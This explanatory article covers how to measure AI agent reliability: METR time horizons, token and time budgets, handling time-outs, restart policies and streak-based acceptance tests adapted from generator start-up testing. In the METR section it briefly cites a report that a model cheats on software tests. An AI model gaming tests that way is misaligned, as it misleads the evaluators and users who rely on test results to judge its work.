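Critics reply that METR's headline number leaves out what users most need to know. In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and some commentators said that the model had "broken" the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success rate. He argued that METR's tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95%. He considers reliability the central weakness of generative AI, and points out that nobody has data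 to show whether progress at 95% or 99% follows the same curve.

Marcus is right that METR's task suite has more room at an 80% success rate. The suite is running out of hard tasks, and only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. But the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about 70 minutes, and METR does not face a shortage of tasks at that length. Measuring a 99% horizon would also require many short tasks with almost no errors.

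METR's main reply is that the choice of success rate has little effect on the trend. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. METR expects horizons at higher rates to follow a similar trend. If so, the 99% horizon will reach any given length a fixed number of doublings after the 50% horizon does. For Opus 4.5, the lag is about six doublings under Ord's original model and eleven under the logistic curve. At seven months per doubling, that is about three and a half to six and a half years.

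This is about the speed of progress, while Marcus is asking whether anyone can rely on the agent now. The lag also may not stay fixed. In the original paper, 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the factor was almost 11. Part of the increase may come from the problems with the slope, so it is weak evidence that reliability is falling behind.

The argument for requiring a 99.9% success rate is that tasks build on one another. A research project might need twenty results in a row, each relying on the one before. If each step succeeds or fails independently, an agent with an 80% success rate completes this streak of twenty 1% of the time, while one with a 99.9% rate completes it 98% of the time.

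A chain is less fragile if the agent or its supervisor notices failures. Suppose that an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time, that someone notices nine out of ten failures, and that the agent repeats the step after each of these. A step then ends correctly with probability

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97.6%

and all twenty do so 61% of the time, at a cost of about 24 attempts instead of 20. Many experiments in machine learning are also cheap to repeat and easy to isolate from other systems, so a failure there costs less than a mistake in surgery. The case for 99.9% is strongest where errors are hard to notice or impossible to undo.

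Requiring a higher success rate would not make the tasks more realistic. Nathan Witkin warns in *Against the METR graph* that people risk reading too much even into the 80% figures. METR's tasks are all scored automatically and involve no other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. In the cost formula, this means the suite mostly measures p on tasks where L is low, and p might be different on tasks where one wrong action does lasting damage.

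Developers can apply a stricter standard without estimating a 99% horizon. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly in all five independent attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, November 2026). Under the coin model, its average success rate on a single attempt is therefore between 62.5%, if it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and 91%, if all the questions are equally hard for it.

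METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the corresponding 99% horizon is 35 minutes under Ord's original model and just under a minute under a logistic curve with the slope from Opus 4.5.

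The update also includes work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. An agent that never succeeds at a type of task has no time horizon for it at any required success rate, however well it does on software tasks.

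Data from real work may eventually settle some of these questions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used OpenAI's internal figures and found that the real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Real work is a useful check because it includes the messy tasks that benchmarks leave out. However, OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and if they assign harder ones as the models improve, the success rate at a given task length will understate the progress.

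## Setting the runtime budget

The booking agent from the first section succeeds more often with an hour per attempt than with ten minutes, so a single reported rate is one point on a curve. Let T be the time at which an attempt first reaches a correct result, with T infinite if it never does. The curve is

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

which is the share of attempts that succeed by time t. For the booking agent, with t in minutes, F(10) = 0.7 and F(60) = 0.85.

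The success rate F cannot fall as the time limit t grows, but it can level off below 1. If half of all attempts fail in ways the agent cannot recover from, no time limit will raise the success rate above 50%. Curves for two agents can also cross. One agent might succeed 60% of the time within ten minutes and 65% within an hour, while another succeeds 40% and 90% of the time. This happened in *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms that move objects between bins, where one model ranked third on one summary of the time curves and first on another.

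Most graders check only the final result, and an agent with time left can break a working solution. The success rate they measure can therefore fall as the time limit rises, even though F can't. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, a study of when to restart coding agents, Jain and Vedam (2026) avoided this problem by running hidden tests after every action and recording when they first passed.

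### Minutes, tokens and dollars

A time horizon measures human working time, so a horizon of 16 hours is a poor guide to how long a user will wait for an agent. METR does not report exact running times because they vary greatly with the provider and setup.

A limit in minutes suits tasks where a customer is waiting, but it makes the result depend on the speed of the server. An agent that has to write 60,000 tokens finishes in ten minutes at 100 tokens per second and in twenty at 50, so a busy server can cause a time-out in a run that would otherwise have succeeded. A token limit avoids this problem but is less useful for comparing models, since they divide text into tokens differently and their prices per token differ. A dollar limit allows that comparison until a provider changes its prices. Some evaluators instead limit the number of turns, meaning calls to the model.

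The choice of unit can affect which agent looks better. *BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) tested coding agents on 101 bugs in Microsoft's business software, with a limit of 30 minutes per attempt and no limit on turns or cost. Using GitHub Copilot, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 65.1% of the bugs and took 314 seconds on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex fixed 55.8% and took 106 seconds. The two ran on slightly different versions of the benchmark. With a two-minute limit, the faster model might have fixed more bugs.

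The number of tokens an agent needs is loosely related to how long the task takes a human. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, using the successful run by any agent that used the fewest tokens on each task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens needed grows as a power of the human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task sixty times as long would need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that rises much faster, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and AISI says the full analysis is forthcoming.

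A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

### How far the budget moves the score

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular tested whether common budget limits were causing evaluators to underestimate what agents could do. They gave models 10 to 50 times the usual budget on cybersecurity tasks. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's agents compressed their earlier history so that long attempts would fit into the model's context. One set of long runs gives the success rate at every budget up to the maximum, because the evaluator can count how many attempts had succeeded by each point. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a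 tighter limit, which may be false if it knows its budget and paces itself.

According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the first 5.4 points take another 2 million tokens, but the same gain beyond 50 million would take another 50 million.

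AISI later extended the work to other kinds of task.

| Tasks | Budget in tokens | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 10 million to 50 million | About 8% of tasks solved for the first time |
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance up about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance up about 22% |
| Health questions | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

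AISI suggests that extra budget helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Agents can't check their answers to health questions this way.

A larger token budget can also lengthen measured time horizons. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress appears faster at the larger budget. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper.

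The budget matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score may falsely reassure people. A test that stops at 2.5 million tokens is a poor measure of what an attacker willing to use 50 million could do. Cost is no obstacle, since AISI's runs with the 50-million limit averaged around $10 and none reached $60.

AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its horizon estimates because, without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the horizon. The capped estimates are useful for comparing models, but they understate what each model can do. AISI also cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, although it ran enough to show that they rise with the budget.

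### When an attempt runs out of time

Evaluators handle time-outs in different ways. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), a study of agents whose tools malfunction, counts an attempt as a failure if it reaches the 3,000-second limit. Sun and Hansen instead rerun any attempt that produces no submission, including one that never finishes, until the agent submits something.

Suppose an agent submits a correct answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and runs out of time on the remaining 20%. If time-outs count as failures, its success rate is 60%. If the evaluator reruns each time-out until the agent answers, the rate is 0.6/0.8, or 75%, and the chance of five successes in a row rises from 8% to 24%. The 75% figure measures how often the agent is right when it answers, so it overstates how often a customer would get a correct answer within the time limit.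 In BC-Bench, the effect is probably small because the average attempt took only a few minutes.

Counting a time-out as a failure gives the correct value of F at the limit if every attempt had the same limit. But it treats an agent that was a minute away from success the same as one that had submitted a wrong answer. It also gives wrong estimates when limits vary. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 attempts with a 30-minute limit, decides this was too short, and runs another 50 with a 60-minute limit. In each batch, 20 attempts succeed in the first 30 minutes. In the second batch, 15 more succeed in the next 30 minutes and 15 are still running at the end. The estimated success rate within an hour depends on how the evaluator treats the 30 attempts that were stopped at 30 minutes.

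| Attempts stopped at 30 minutes | Estimate of F(60) |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 55 of 100, or 55% |
| Discarded | 55 of 70, or 79% |
| Count as unfinished | 70% |

The last row comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a trial before it ends. It treats a stopped attempt as "right-censored", meaning the evaluator knows only that T is greater than 30 minutes. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses each attempt for as long as it ran. Here, 60 of the 100 attempts had not succeeded after half an hour. Of the 30 that were allowed to continue, half had still not succeeded after an hour. The estimated chance of no success within an hour is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the estimated chance of success is 70%.

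A wrong submission differs from an unfinished attempt because more time would not help. Suppose half of an agent's attempts end with a wrong answer after 5 minutes and the other half succeed after 20. If the evaluator treated the wrong answers as unfinished, the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be 100% instead of the true 50%, because every attempt still running at 20 minutes succeeded. Arkhangelskiy therefore gives a permanent failure, such as an item lost outside the robot's workspace, an infinite T. A robot that is slow but still working when time runs out counts as unfinished.

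The method also requires that the stopping time not depend on how the attempt is going. A limit fixed in advance meets this condition. If an evaluator instead stops attempts that look hopeless, the estimate will be too high because the remaining attempts are the promising ones.

Survival analysis has begun to appear in research on LLM agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves for the step at which an agent ends an episode by making a claim, and treats agents that reach step 20 without one as unfinished. However, no estimator can show what happens beyond the longest limit tested. Finding out requires longer runs, which may produce few additional successes. Jain and Vedam took four software problems that an agent had never solved in 30 calls to the model and ran 20 new attempts with a limit of 60. The only success came at call 17, within the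 original limit. Most of the other attempts ended because the agent had sent three badly formatted tool requests in a row, usually after call 30. With so few attempts, the true rate of success after call 30 could still be as high as about 14%, but on these problems the original time-outs were close to plain failures.

### Restarting under a total budget

So far, the limit has applied to a single attempt. A user may instead have a fixed amount of time for the whole job and divide it among several attempts. The best limit for each attempt can then be much shorter than the limit that gives a single attempt its highest success rate.

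An agent might succeed after 10 minutes in 30% of attempts, after 100 minutes in another 20%, and never in the rest, which run until someone stops them. A 100-minute limit gives a 50% success rate, compared with 30% for a 10-minute limit. But if the user stops each attempt at a cutoff t and restarts until one succeeds, the 10-minute cutoff is much faster on average.

Let M be the average time to the first success. One attempt lasts min(T, t), which is either the time it takes to succeed or the cutoff, whichever comes first. With probability 1 − F(t) the attempt fails, and the user is back at the beginning with an average of M still to go. So

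M = E[min(T, t)] + (1 − F(t)) M

M = E[min(T, t)] / F(t)

With a 10-minute cutoff, every attempt lasts 10 minutes, so M = 10/0.3, or about 33 minutes. With a 100-minute cutoff, 30% of attempts last 10 minutes and 70% last 100, so the average attempt lasts 73 minutes and M = 73/0.5, or 146 minutes. The table adds other cutoffs and the chance of at least one success when the user has 100 minutes in total.

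| Cutoff | Success rate per attempt | Average time to first success | Chance of success within 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30% | 33 minutes | 97% |
| 50 minutes | 30% | 127 minutes | 51% |
| 99 minutes | 30% | 241 minutes | 30% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 146 minutes | 50% |
| 200 minutes | 50% | 246 minutes | 50% |

The 99-minute cutoff does badly because it stops long attempts just before they would succeed, after they have used nearly all the time they need. The last column also shows why a pass@k score should be reported with its total time budget. Ten 10-minute attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success, but together they use as much time as one 100-minute attempt.

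These figures, like any gain from retries, depend on the user being able to recognize a success. They also assume that starting again takes no time, but setup would have to take more than 84 minutes per attempt before the 100-minute cutoff became quicker. The short cutoff's advantage depends more on the share of quick successes. If that share fell from 30% to below about 2.3%, with slow successes still at 20%, the longer cutoff would be quicker. These comparisons are for a single success; a rule that requires several in a row penalizes the extra failures that a short cutoff produces.

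Irregular's "cost per success" is the same formula with dollars in place of minutes: the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A very small budget produces hardly any successes, so each one is expensive. A very large budget is partly spent on agents that are already on the wrong track. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose as they increased the budget, and they suggest looking for the lowest point. There may be more than one low point, as in the table, so an evaluator who stops increasing the budget as soon as the cost rises could miss a lower one.

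In 1993, the computer scientists Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman showed that if the user knows F, the best plan is to use the same cutoff every time, the t that makes M smallest. Each attempt starts from scratch, so the cutoff that was best for the first attempt is still best after a failure.

If F is unknown, they proposed cutoffs that follow the sequence 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in some unit of time. Longer attempts are rarer, so that each length receives about the same total time. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025), a more recent paper on the same problem, gives the guarantee that if the best plan takes an average time of M, this one takes at most on the order of M log M, so not knowing F adds only a logarithmic factor.

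The choice of unit still matters when time is short. In the example, the sequence takes about 41 minutes on average with a 10-minute unit, not much more than the 33 minutes with the best cutoff. With a one-minute unit, the first 30 attempts last at most 8 minutes each, which is too short to succeed, so the first attempt that is long enough starts only after 64 minutes.

### Testing restarts on coding agents

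Mathematically, restarts help when successes tend to come early, but whether they do for a particular agent has to be measured. Jain and Vedam tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on seven problems from a Python mathematics library. Each model made five attempts per problem, with a limit of 30 calls. Luna succeeded in 29 of its 35 attempts, mostly early on, while DeepSeek succeeded in 24 and often needed more than 16 calls. They then used the recorded attempts to calculate how restarts would have performed within the same 30 calls.

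| Policy, 30 calls in total | Luna | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| One uninterrupted attempt | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| Restart after 16 calls | 85.1% | 26.3% |
| Luby sequences | 45.7% to 67.4% | 0% |

A cutoff that slightly helped one model severely hurt the other. The Luby sequences did poorly on both because 30 calls were too few to reach the long attempts, and DeepSeek never got an attempt long enough to succeed. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets no limit on total time.

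Even Luna's gain of 2.3 points comes from only one failed attempt, at a problem that the model's four other attempts solved within nine calls. When Jain and Vedam chose the cutoff using six problems and tested it on the seventh, restarting was 7.3 points worse than letting the agent continue. They also tried the 16-call cutoff on new problems. On seven of these, Luna always succeeded within 15 calls, so the cutoff never applied. On five harder ones, Luna succeeded once in 25 attempts, at call 23, which the cutoff would have prevented.

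A fixed cutoff ignores what the agent has done so far, so a natural alternative is to restart only the attempts that seem to be failing. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this idea in *Continue or Restart?*, using 147,002 recorded attempts by four combinations of model and agent software. They trained programs to predict failure from the first 20,000 tokens of an attempt. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same problem, the predictors picked out the successful one about half the time, no better than chance. They could partly tell hard problems from easy ones, but restarting an attempt doesn't make the problem easier.

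Srinivasan and colleagues then calculated the effect of restarting the less promising half of attempts at 20,000 tokens, with a shared limit of 75,000 for the original and its replacement. In all four combinations, agents solved about 5 to 8 percentage points more problems without restarts. Continuing had both a higher success rate and a lower average cost in 216 of 224 variations of the budget and stopping rule. Nearly all attempts were still running at 20,000 tokens, so stopping there resembles a nine-minute cutoff in the example above, where the first successes come at ten minutes.

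Better predictions would not be enough by themselves. Suppose half of all running attempts would succeed if left alone, and an alarm correctly flags 90% of those that would fail but also 10% of those that would succeed. The user restarts every flagged attempt, and a fresh one succeeds within the remaining budget with probability r. Restarting rescues a share 0.5 × 0.9 × r of attempts and spoils a share 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − r), so the success rate changes by

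0.45r − 0.05(1 − r) = 0.5r − 0.05

If r is 0.8, the alarm adds 35 percentage points. If r is zero, because the problem is too hard or the remaining budget is too small, the same alarm subtracts 5 points. Jain and Vedam use this example to argue that an alarm's accuracy is a poor guide to its value.

Restarts look better when the agent keeps some of its work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that predicts failure and can carry the code edits from a stopped attempt into the next one. In one setting that Srinivasan and colleagues cite, this raised the success rate of the model Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch reached only 66.8%. Jain and Vedam tested a related method in which the agent lost its conversation history but had to keep its edits. The agent succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without the intervention, and cost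 57% more. The freedom to discard bad edits may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

An attempt that starts with edits from a stopped attempt is not a fresh start, so the formula for M does not apply to it. When claiming reliability, the evaluator should count the stopped attempt and its continuation as one attempt with one budget.

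## How a streak requirement works

Once an evaluator has chosen a grader and a time limit, the agent has a definite success probability p on the task. A requirement of "five in a row" then determines how hard the test is to pass, but the phrase can describe three different rules:

- The first five attempts must all succeed.
- Five successes in a row must appear somewhere within a set number of attempts, such as 100.
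- Five successes in a row must appear eventually, however many attempts that takes.

Suppose an agent must succeed five times in a row to pass. If it succeeds half the time, it has a 3% chance of passing in its first five attempts. Its chance rises to 81% if the streak can occur anywhere in 100 attempts, and it is certain to pass eventually if there is no limit on attempts.

If the first k attempts must all succeed, the chance of passing is simply pass^k, or p^k.

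With no limit on attempts, the chance of passing is 1 for any p above zero. If the attempts are split into separate blocks of k, each block is all successes with probability p^k, so the chance of no streak in the first m blocks is at most (1 − p^k)^m. This bound shrinks towards zero as m grows, even when p is small. An agent with p = 0.1 needs about 100,000 blocks of five, on average, to get one that is all successes.

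### A streak within a set number of attempts

The chance of a streak within n attempts takes more work, because streaks can start anywhere and overlap. Let u(n) be the chance that a streak of length k has appeared by attempt n. It is zero for n below k and p^k for n = k. After that,

u(n + 1) = u(n) + [1 − u(n − k)] × (1 − p) × p^k

The added term is the chance that the first streak ends at attempt n + 1. This requires the latest k attempts to succeed and the attempt just before them to fail, because a success there would have completed the streak one attempt earlier. There must also be no streak in the n − k attempts before that failure. *Run related probability function and their application to start-up demonstration tests* (Bi, Oh and Cho, 2016) traces the recurrence to Todhunter's 1865 history of probability, and the problem dates back to the time of Abraham de Moivre in the eighteenth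 century.

For a coin-flip agent, with p = 0.5 and k = 5, u(5) is 1/32, or 3.1%. Each attempt from the sixth to the tenth adds 1/64, which brings the total to 10.9%. From the eleventh attempt the additions get smaller, because the agent may already have passed. The total reaches 25% after 20 attempts, 55% after 50 and 81% after 100.

| Success probability p | First five attempts | Within 20 attempts | Within 100 attempts | No limit |
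|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.09% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 25% | 81% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 73% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 99.3% | Over 99.99% | 100% |

With 100 attempts, the test can't distinguish the booking agent, with p = 0.7, from one with p = 0.9. Requiring the first five attempts to succeed separates them much better, but the better agent will miss that requirement 41% of the time.

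A rule that requires more than one streak must also specify how to count them. *Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2022) describes several conventions. If an agent needs two streaks of five successes and the count restarts after each streak, ten successes in a row are enough. If streaks may overlap, six are enough, because attempts one to five and two to six both qualify. A third convention counts an unbroken run of five or more successes as one streak, however long it is, so the agent has to fail between its two streaks and cannot meet the requirement if it always succeeds.

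### How many attempts a streak takes

Let E(k) be the average number of attempts an agent needs to get k successes in a row. It must first get k − 1 in a row, which takes E(k − 1) attempts on average, and then make one more attempt. If that attempt succeeds, the streak is complete. If it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, the count resets to zero and the agent needs another E(k) attempts on average. So

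E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p)E(k)

E(k) = [E(k − 1) + 1] / p

Since E(0) = 0, the formula gives E(1) = 1/p and E(2) = 1/p + 1/p². Each further success in the streak adds another power of 1/p, and summing the series gives

E(k) = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^k = (p^−k − 1) / (1 − p)

For a fair coin this becomes 2(2^k − 1). *Generalization of Arithmetico-Geometric Series and the Expectation Value of a k-Run* (Khare, 2024) derives the same formula in a different way and calls it well established.

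| Success probability p | One success | Three in a row | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,110 | 111,110 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14 | 62 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 6.9 |

An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts needs, on average, nine times as many attempts as one that succeeds on 90% to succeed once, but about 16,000 times as many to succeed five times in a row. A streak requirement can therefore greatly increase the number of attempts an agent needs to pass by repeated guessing, provided that each guess counts as a separate attempt.

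These averages are a poor guide to how long any one test will last, because a few very long tests pull them up. The coin-flip agent needs 62 attempts on average to get five successes in a row, but it has a slightly better than even chance of finishing within 44 and a 19% chance of not finishing within 100.

Even a fairly good agent can take a long time to achieve a long streak. The booking agent needs about 16 attempts on average to get five successes in a row, but about 4,200 to get twenty. At ten minutes each, 4,200 attempts take up to 29 days of continuous testing.

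### Start-up tests for generators

Engineers faced the same problem with equipment that has to start when someone needs it. In a start-up demonstration test, a buyer starts a machine repeatedly and decides from the results whether to accept it. *Some binary start-up demonstration tests and associated inferential methods* (Balakrishnan, Koutras and Milienos, 2013) gives batteries, lawn mowers, fire alarms and power generators as examples. In 1983, Hahn and Gage studied a test that accepts the machine once it has started k times in a row and ignores any earlier failures. In 1993, Viveros and Balakrishnan derived the average length of this test and gave advice on planning one.

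A hospital buying an emergency generator might ask for twenty successful starts in a row. According to Bi and colleagues, this takes about 22 starts on average if each one succeeds with probability 0.99, 36 if the probability is 0.95 and 72 if it is 0.90. They also calculated that a generator with a success probability of 0.99 has a 78% chance of achieving a streak of 25 on its first 25 starts, while one with a probability of 0.90 has a 7% chance. But the weaker generator has a 75% chance of passing if the buyer allows 170 starts.

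Hahn and Gage's rule can accept a machine but never reject one. In the formal description by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the set of results that lead to rejection is empty. A generator that starts only half the time would eventually start twenty times in a row, after about 2.1 million attempts on average. Any real buyer would give up long before that, but unless the rule says when to stop, the seller can always ask for a few more starts.

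*Start-up demonstration tests with rejection of units upon observing d failures* (Balakrishnan and Chan, 2000) analyses a test that solves this problem. The buyer accepts the machine if it succeeds k times in a row before its d-th failure, and otherwise rejects it. Vance and McDonald studied the underlying model in 1979, in work on sampling plans based on runs.

### The effect of a cap on failures

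A cap on failures also makes the chance of passing easy to calculate. Every failure resets the streak, so the agent has one fresh start at the beginning and another after each failure. From any fresh start, it gets k successes before its next failure with probability p^k. It has d fresh starts before its d-th failure, and they all fall short with probability (1 − p^k)^d. The chance of passing is therefore

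1 − (1 − p^k)^d

*Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (Valentini, Forlivesi and Chiani, 2026) uses an equivalent result for quantum computers. Its error-correction procedure repeats a set of measurements until it gets the same result several times in a row. The paper shows that the number of faulty rounds before the first such run of error-free rounds follows a geometric distribution, which describes the number of failed tries before a first success. Here, each try is a fresh start that succeeds with probability p^k.

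Suppose an agent must succeed five times in a row before its third failure, and its success rate on each attempt is p. If p = 0.5, then p^5 = 0.03125 and the chance of passing is 1 − 0.96875³, or 9%. If p = 0.9, then p^5 = 0.59049 and the chance is 1 − 0.40951³, or 93%.

| Agent must get five in a row before | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its first failure | 3.1% | 17% | 59% |
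| Its third failure | 9.1% | 42% | 93% |
| Its tenth failure | 27% | 84% | 99.99% |
| No cap | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a cap of one failure, an agent must succeed on its first five attempts. Raising the cap to three helps the agent with p = 0.9 a great deal, because one failure no longer disqualifies it, but the agent with p = 0.5 still fails about ten times out of eleven.

The cap also shortens the test. Each attempt adds 1 − p failures on average, so the average length of the test is the average number of failures divided by 1 − p. The i-th failure happens only if the first i fresh starts all fall short, which has probability (1 − p^k)^i. Adding these probabilities from i = 1 to d and dividing by 1 − p gives

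average length = [1 − (1 − p^k)^d] × (p^−k − 1) / (1 − p)

With a cap on failures, the average length of the test is the chance of passing multiplied by the average length without a cap. The table shows the results for a generator that must start twenty times in a row, with and without rejection at the third failure.

| Success probability p | Average starts without a cap | Average starts with the cap | Chance of passing with the cap |
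|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 22 | 22 | 99.4% |
| 0.95 | 36 | 26 | 74% |
| 0.90 | 72 | 23 | 32% |
| 0.50 | 2.1 million | 6 | 0.0003% |

The cap costs the best generator almost nothing, and it ends the test of the worst one after about six starts.

With a cap on failures, the average test length rises and then falls as p increases, because very poor machines reach the cap quickly and very good ones complete the streak quickly. Chan, Ng and Balakrishnan (2008) point out in *Statistical inference for start-up demonstration tests with rejection of units* that you therefore can't estimate p just by matching the observed average length to the formula. For example, if the test requires five successes in a row before the third failure, an average of about 6.5 attempts fits both p = 0.61 and p = 0.9. They propose two other methods instead.

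### Choosing the streak and the cap

Smith and Griffith derived procedures for choosing the streak length and the cap together. The choice is a compromise because a longer streak makes the test harder for every agent, while a higher cap makes it easier.

Suppose an evaluator wants an agent with p = 0.9 to pass at least 90% of the time and one with p = 0.5 to pass at most 1% of the time. If the evaluator requires five successes in a row before the third failure, the better agent passes often enough, but the weaker one passes far more than 1% of the time. If the evaluator requires eight in a row, the better agent passes often enough only if up to four failures are allowed, and the weaker agent then passes 1.9% of the time. The shortest streak that meets both conditions is nine in a row before the fifth failure, with which the better agent passes 91.4% of the time and the weaker agent 0.97%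 of the time.

The test takes the better agent about 14 attempts on average, but it can take up to 45 if the agent repeatedly gets eight successes and then fails. Each failure resets the streak to zero, even though such a record would contain far more successes than failures.

### Accepting on total successes

A test can avoid this waste by counting total successes as well as streaks. In 2004, Gera proposed accepting a machine when it reached either a required streak or a required total, regardless of how many times it failed. *A New Start-Up Demonstration Test* (Gera, 2010) added a cap on failures, so the machine must reach either target before it fails a set number of times. Gera found that well-chosen targets can make this test shorter than one that uses only a streak and a cap.

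Under one such rule, the same evaluator would accept an agent that gets either ten successes in a row or 14 in total before its fourth failure.

| Rule | p = 0.9 passes | p = 0.5 passes | Average attempts at p = 0.9 | Longest possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in a row before the fifth failure | 91.4% | 0.97% | 14.4 | 45 |
| Ten in a row, or 14 in total, before the fourth failure | 92.1% | 0.83% | 13.2 | 17 |

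The combined rule is slightly better at telling the two agents apart, and quicker. If an agent succeeds nine times, fails once and then succeeds five more times, it passes at attempt 15. If only a streak of ten counted, it would still need five more successes in a row. The test lasts at most 17 attempts, because by then the agent must have either 14 successes or four failures.

The saving depends on the targets. Adding a total to an existing rule without changing anything else always makes the test easier to pass, so part of any reduction in test length may come from a lower standard. In the example, the evaluator avoids this by lengthening the streak from nine to ten and rejecting at the fourth failure instead of the fifth.

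If attempts are independent and the success probability p stays the same, the order of successes and failures adds no information about p beyond the total. A streak matters more when the order itself is important, for example when a user needs twenty correct results in a row.

### Other ways to treat failures

In 2008, Smith and Griffith introduced three more rules, one of which rejects a machine only after a set number of failures in a row. This is more lenient than counting all failures, because a single success resets the failure count. An agent that succeeds half the time has an 18% chance of getting five successes in a row before three failures in a row, about twice its chance of getting them before three failures in total. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.4% chance. Other tests depend on how close together the failures are. For example, Antzoulakos and colleagues proposed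 rejecting a machine if two failures occur within a short window before it completes its streak.

*Two-Stage Start-Up Demonstration Testing* proposes a stricter requirement for machines that have already failed a certain number of times. An evaluator might require five successes in a row before an agent's second failure and, if the agent falls short, ten in a row before its third. The coin-flip agent would pass 6% of the time and the agent with p = 0.9 would pass 89%. If five in a row at any point before the third failure were enough, they would pass 9% and 93% of the time.

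Engineers have also studied tests in which someone repairs the machine after its first failure. For an agent, the equivalent is a developer who reads the log of a failed attempt and rewrites the instructions. Suppose this raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, and the agent must get five in a row before its third failure. It has one fresh start at the old success probability and two at the new one, so its chance of passing is

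1 − (1 − 0.5^5) × (1 − 0.9^5)² = 84%

This is lower than the 93% for an agent that had p = 0.9 from the beginning, because the old version had already used one of the three allowed failures. Restarting both counts after a repair would be fairer, since the repaired agent is a different agent. But if developers can restart the counts after every change, they can get around the cap by making trivial changes.

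The same formula shows how misleading unreported restarts can be. Suppose a developer runs up to ten series of five attempts, abandoning each at its first failure, and publishes only the one with five successes. Readers would think that the first five attempts had all succeeded, which has a 3% chance for the coin-flip agent and 17% for the booking agent. The actual chances of producing such a series are 27% and 84%, the same as with a cap of ten failures.

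*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes a related problem with programs that sort items into two classes. If developers choose a program's settings after a test so that it passes without failures, the program can look more reliable than it would if they had chosen the settings beforehand. To prevent both problems, an evaluator has to choose the agent's configuration and the first attempt that counts before testing begins, and report every failure after that.

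## When a streak makes brute-force sampling cheap or expensive

Brute-force sampling means making many independent tries in the hope that one is right. Requiring five successes in a row protects against it only if every try counts as an attempt, because an agent that rarely succeeds then needs a great many attempts to complete the streak. If the agent can test many candidate solutions before submitting one, the whole batch counts as a single attempt, and five successful batches in a row can be easy to get.

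### Sampling between attempts and inside them

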